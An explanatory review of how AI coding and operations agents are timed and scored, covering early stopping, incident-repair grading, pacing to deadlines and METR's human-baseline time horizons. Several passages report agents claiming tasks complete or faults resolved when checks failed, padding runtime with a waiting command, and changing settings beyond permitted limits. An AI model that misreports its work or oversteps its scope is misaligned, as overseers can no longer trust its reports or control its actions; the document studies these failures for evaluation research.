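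Better stopping would also solve the tasks in runs where a later edit permanently broke a correct patch. If every run had stopped at its first correct patch, Laguna's solve rate on the multilingual tasks would have been about 52% instead of 48%, and Qwen3-Coder's rate on the Python tasks would have risen by only about half a point, from 43.8%. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five failed runs in which the agent wrote a patch identical to the official fix and later destroyed it. All five patches passed when resubmitted. The true count in their data could be higher, because a correct patch doesn't have to match the official one.

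Between 1% and 4% of the solved runs in each setting reached a limit on steps or on the amount of text the model could take in. Cim and colleagues counted these runs as ending at their final step. The agent might have kept working without the limit, so the delays in these runs are right-censored, but there are too few of them to move a median much. The medians also leave out runs that reached a limit with no correct patch, just as a median solved time leaves out timeouts. This omission matters more, because with a higher step limit some of those runs might have reached a correct patch late and raised the medians.

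### Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

In practice, an agent has to use its own tests to decide when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models to study what happens after those tests pass. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, typically ran 18 more commands after its first pass. Those commands accounted for 66% of the runs' cost in SWE-agent and 42% in mini-SWE-agent. In 80% to 87% of these mini-SWE-agent runs, the model submitted the patch it already had when its tests first passed.

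Yang and colleagues tried a rule that submits the patch once the agent has run its tests twice on the same version and passed both times. On 386 new runs, the rule cut cost by 23% and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points, but the data could not rule out a larger loss.

They also worked out when early stopping does harm:

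change in solve rate = −(share of runs the rule stops) × (share of those whose patch would have changed later) × (net repairs per change)

Net repairs are the share of changed patches that would have gone from wrong to correct, minus the share that would have gone from correct to wrong. Suppose the rule stops 80% of runs, 40% of those would have changed their patch later, and the changes would have repaired 15% of these patches and broken 5%. Net repairs are then 10%, and the solve rate falls by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 3.2 points. In the real data, early stopping lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where 40% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, and by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, where only 10% would have. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the solve rate.

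Agents can also declare success without ever reaching a correct state. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents extend their own code over a series of steps. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden ones. Few failures came from running out of time. The agents left so much of their time unused that these runs can't show whether a longer limit would help.

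### Repairing a system that is still running

A correct patch is correct as soon as the agent writes it, but a live service can take minutes to recover after the right change, and the recovery may not last. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in running business software, such as a workplace chat system. They ran ten models on 20 tasks, for 3,000 runs in total.

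Grading starts after the agent stops on its own or reaches the limit. The service then has to handle three minutes of traffic with acceptable speed and few enough errors. The repair also has to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted scope.

Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and a quarter took it after more than 7.7 minutes. In 457 of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, the agent never took a correct action. If the published median excludes those runs, the median for all runs is between 3.3 and 7.7 minutes.

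Agents made a full fix, meaning they carried out every action in the reference solution, in 1,638 runs (55%), but only 966 of those runs passed. Of the 672 (41%) that failed, 340 failed only because the service was still performing badly, and 329 failed a safety check. A separate results table has more total passes than these counts allow, so the true failure rate for full fixes may be several points below 41%.

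In some of the 340 runs, the agent stopped too soon, while a queue was still emptying or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as duplicated records, and the service could not recover until someone cleared it, however long the agent waited. When a script carried out the same actions, it passed every task. The script may have acted sooner, before as much damage had built up, though Fu and colleagues did not test this.

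Many of the 329 agents that failed a safety check had spoiled their own repair. In 38 runs, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. In 145 runs, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe.

One might expect agents that waited longer before declaring success to do better, but they did worse:

| Time from last correct action to declaration | Runs | Pass rate |
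|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Harder tasks don't explain this, because within the same task, agents that declared within two minutes usually did better than those that waited at least five, by 20 percentage points on average. Fu and colleagues recommend testing the service under load and otherwise leaving the fix alone. The advice is sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove that waiting does harm. An agent may wait because it can see that the service isn't recovering, in which case the failed repair causes the delay.

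Even a test under load can mislead if it is too brief. In a separate experiment, the researchers set up a process that brought the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. The first correct state in those runs could be one that lasted less than a second.

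Only 325 of the 3,000 runs reached the one-hour limit or the cap on steps without a declaration. The agent had repaired the system in 8 of them, so requiring a declaration would have removed very few passes.

More time could have raised some models' pass rates. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59%, and about 40 of its 300 runs reached a limit without a declaration. If all of those had succeeded, its pass rate would have been about 72%. The same calculation raises Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate only from 44% to 47%.

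### Do agents pace themselves?

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) removed the time limits from existing benchmarks to see how long agents would work. In a preliminary study, they used ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes.

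GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the task, and scored 82.0%. Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. A 60-minute limit would probably leave Sol's score almost unchanged. If runs unfinished at 60 minutes scored zero, Opus 5's average could not exceed 50%, because at least half of its runs lasted 93 minutes or more. Sol would then lead by at least 30 points.

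If the harness graded the unfinished programs instead, either model could come first. If exactly half of Opus 5's runs had ended by 60 minutes and averaged 96.8%, the other half would need to average 67.2% at that point for the two models to tie. Nobody graded the programs at 60 minutes, and the median doesn't show how many runs had ended by then.

It is also unclear how much of Opus 5's lead came from its longer runs, because the two models also differ in ability and ran in different harnesses. In an earlier set of runs with older models, Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes and GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5, but their scores were much closer, at 65.1% and 60.5%. The longest GPT-5.5 run took 38 minutes, so a 60-minute limit could not have cut off any of that model's runs.

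*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that GPT-5.5 could have scored higher on ProgramBench by doing more work. The researchers gave the model up to 1,200 calls per task and told it how many were left. In a harness that let it choose one action at a time, it used only about 18% of them, and its score stayed near 64% whether the allowance was 400, 800 or 1,200 calls. A larger allowance did help in a harness that made the model review its progress and compare options before each new piece of work. There it used most of the 1,200 calls and scored 71.5%.

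On the full AgentTime suite of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, Sol's median runtime with no requested duration was 6 minutes, so it did not always run for 30 minutes. For the main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for a set time. They usually tested three durations per task, each four times as long as the one before.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
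|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in runtime when the request was 16 times as long | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When given the shortest time requested for each task, it exceeded that limit 79% of the time. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers swapped the harnesses on some of the tasks, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

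Astra kept to the requested time but didn't always spend all of it working. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that paused until the time was up. In another 24, it rechecked earlier work. The end time of such runs is a poor measure of how long the task took.

Each of the three models scored the same at the shortest and longest requested times on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on about a quarter. Some gains were large. On one desktop task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked for an hour.

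### Hidden and announced deadlines

A replay can mislead if the agent would have worked differently had it known the deadline. One Terminal-Bench task from AgentTime, which involves building a computer-aided design model, shows how much this can matter:

| Requested time | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 13.4 min | 10.0 min | 5.2 min |
| 20 min | 15.6 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
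| 80 min | 20.4 min | 80.8 min | 80.8 min |

Suppose an evaluator had only the 80-minute runs and counted only work finished within 25 minutes. Fable's run would have finished in time, while Sol's and Astra's would be timeouts. But all three agents finished within 21 minutes when asked for 20, so a solve curve drawn from the 80-minute runs would make Sol and Astra look too slow for a limit they can easily meet. The curve would be a much better guide for Fable, which hardly adjusts to the requested time.

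Agents that adjust their pace don't necessarily solve more. Nabi and colleagues tested this with a token budget on 136 short Python repair tasks, using a small open model. They ran each task four times in each condition, and some prompts contained an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo:

| Condition | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| No tight budget | 73.5% |
| Budget enforced, nothing added to the prompt | 53.5% |
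| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% |
| Budget enforced and announced | 57.9% |

The solve rate was 2.8 points lower with the budget announcement than with an unrelated placebo sentence (95% interval for the change, −6.2 to +0.7). Without the placebo, the announcement would have appeared to raise the solve rate by 4.4 points. The result may not carry over to stronger agents with hours to plan, or to limits set in minutes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated better when they were told the time left at every turn than when they were told only the total at the start.

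## Human solve times as a measure of task difficulty

Evaluators time people as well as agents because the time a person needs is a common measure of task difficulty. METR's time horizon, for example, is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% success rate. If the human times are too short or too long, the horizon will be too, even if METR scored every agent run correctly. Human times can also have the same flaw as agents' solved times, because they usually come only from people who finished.

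### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, ranging from picking the right file, which takes a few seconds, to projects that take many hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to work in the same computing environment as the agents. The professionals earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others who tried the same task.

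The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. One very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it predicted agents' results better, and because human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that someone is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

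Failed attempts don't count toward a task's length. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded (an appendix gives the total as about 460). For 21 tasks, nobody succeeded or nobody tried, so a researcher estimated the length. On a few machine learning research tasks, people instead had eight hours to score as high as they could. METR set the length of these tasks at eight hours, and an agent has to match the average human score. Slow people still count here, because they lower that average.

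METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human task length, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is 50%. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so if every human time doubled, the same curve would fit with *h* doubled.

### When two people out of five give up

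Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The median of all five times is 4 hours, however long the other two people would have needed to finish. Those two people's times are right-censored, like those of agents stopped at a time limit.

| Treatment of the two who gave up | Task length |
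|---|---|
| Left out, geometric mean of the rest | 2.0 hours |
| Counted as 8 hours each, geometric mean of all five | 3.5 hours |
| Counted as more than 8 hours, median of all five | 4.0 hours |
| Counted as more than 8 hours, fitted log-normal curve | 4.9 hours |

The figure in the second row is still too low, because neither person had finished at 8 hours. The figure in the last row is rough, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on only five people.

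If an agent solves half of all tasks like this one, its horizon is 2 hours by METR's method and 4 hours using the median. Leaving out the failed human attempts makes the task look shorter and the agent less capable.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Nearly everyone finishes an easy task, so there is little to leave out. On a hard one, only the fastest people finish, and their times say little about everyone else's. The size of the effect depends on how much people differ. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of the true task length. With that spread, and with everyone stopping at 8 hours, the calculation gives:

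| True median time | Share who finish | Geometric mean of those who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 1.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

If solve times come only from attempts that succeed within 8 hours, no task can have a measured time above 8 hours, and a 16-hour task will seem only a little longer than an 8-hour one. METR's data are messier. METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task, but many gave up sooner, and most of the very long times are researchers' estimates.

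Kwa and colleagues also had good reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Some people lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so they could move to a task where they expected to earn more. Someone who quits after 20 minutes for better-paid work provides almost no information about whether the task takes one hour or ten.

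METR's method gives its human testers a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, so by that standard it had already overtaken them. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with the testers' success rates. METR considers the 1.5 hours artificially low because of the pay scheme, which is a fair objection, since people paid to persist would probably have solved more tasks.

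*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become roughly 15 to 18 hours.

### Errors in the other direction

Random errors in human times probably make the best agents' horizons too long. Some of the longest recorded times will be too high because the person happened to be slow or the researcher overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. This is about as large as the correction for failed attempts, but it isn't safe to assume that the two cancel out.

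The bigger problem for the longest tasks is that METR has few measured human times. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more. METR found that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take 4 hours or 64. METR has since warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. An update in November added tasks with much longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

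### The five fastest solvers on Project Euler

Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems whose numerical answers usually require some programming. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used the site's public solve times to calculate time horizons. Their data cover 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by AI systems. They defined each problem's human time as the geometric mean of its five fastest solves.

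The site starts the clock when it publishes a problem, not when someone opens it. A person who starts a Sunday problem on Tuesday and solves it in an hour gets a recorded time of about two days. On a hard problem, such a person can still make the published list of the 100 fastest. The five fastest probably began soon after publication, so their recorded times should be closer to their working times. Using only the fastest solver would reduce the delay further, but one person's time is very noisy.

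The five fastest people are not typical, even among strong solvers. If 100 people started at once and their solve times varied as much as those of METR's testers, the five fastest would average about a fifth of the typical time. With 1,000 people, they would average about a ninth. A problem can therefore look easier just because more people tried it on the first day.

The horizon changes a great deal with the number of solvers used. All times in this table are in hours:

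| Fastest solvers used | Average human time per problem | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.38 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 7.16 | 4.30 | 4.03 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 17.93 | 8.41 | 9.16 |
| 50 | 3.25 | 107.12 | 37.50 | 44.90 |

GPT-5.4's answers are the same in every row, but its horizon rises 40-fold while the average human time rises only 12.5-fold. If every problem's time had risen by the same factor, the horizon would have risen by that factor too, so the slower solvers must have raised the times of some problems, probably the hard ones, by a larger factor than others. The order of the models also changes, with Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini when the baseline uses up to ten solvers and behind when it uses 20 or more.

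These horizons are also imprecise for any given number of solvers. GPT-5.4's horizon is 4.28 hours, with a 90% interval from 2.74 to 10.14 hours. The model succeeded in 88.8% of its attempts, and only three or four of the 50 problems had human times longer than 4.28 hours.

Holmes and Schmitt explain when their horizons would be lower bounds on those from an ideal version of METR's approach, which would time a fixed group of qualified people until they all finished. For every problem, at least as many qualified people as the baseline uses must have started near publication and worked without a break until they submitted the answer. The fastest recorded times would then be no longer than the typical time of the whole group, so a horizon calculated from them should, if anything, be too short.

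That assumption is plausible for one solver per problem and a reasonable guess for five, but it is very unlikely to hold for 50, so the 107-hour figure is not a lower bound. Holmes and Schmitt consider 2.68 hours the strongest claim their data support about GPT-5.4, though they don't treat it as certain, because nobody observed when the solvers started. Some of the fastest people may also have used AI, which would shorten the human times and, by itself, tend to make the horizon too short.

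If human times are too short by different proportions on different problems, the horizon calculated from them is not strictly guaranteed to be a lower bound. This is because results on easy tasks affect the slope of the fitted curve, and therefore where it crosses 50%. For example, METR found that changing Opus 4.6's results to a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes would lower its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

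### Ordering tasks and counting hours

A consistent bias in human times doesn't change how they rank tasks by difficulty. If every recorded time is half the true one, the order stays the same. The growth rate of time horizons also stays the same, because every horizon is halved. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so halving them all would make the trend reach any given length about seven months later.

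In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The Project Euler data show a similar contrast. Holmes and Schmitt measured how fast the tokens an AI system needs per correct answer grow with human time:

tokens per correct answer = *a* × (human time)^*b*

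Multiplying all human times by the same number changes *a* but not *b*. For GPT-5.4, *b* fell from 0.67 with one solver to 0.47 with 50. It stayed below 1 for every baseline, so on problems the model solved at least half the time, its token use grew more slowly than human time.

However, leaving out failed attempts shortens some tasks' measured lengths more than others, so it can put tasks in the wrong order. If all five people finish another task in exactly 3 hours, METR's method ranks it as harder than the example task with a length of 2 hours, which two out of five people couldn't finish in 8. A bias that grows with task length can also distort the trend. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but the 16-hour tasks really take 32. The horizon then doubled five times in the same period, so the true doubling time is 20% shorter. Over the full range of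 METR's task lengths, roughly a factor of 10,000, the same error would shorten it by only 7%. The long-run trend is therefore more reliable than a claim that progress has recently sped up.

Human times, even accurate ones, can also be a poor guide to how tasks rank in difficulty over part of the range. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the reason may be the time people spend reading the instructions or working out how to submit. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw this take up 25% to 75% of the time.

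A claim that an agent can do four hours of human work should rest on accurate solve times and specify whose times they are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. In a small METR test on issues from one of its internal software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', and METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An agent that can do such a task may save a maintainer only 10 or 20 minutes.
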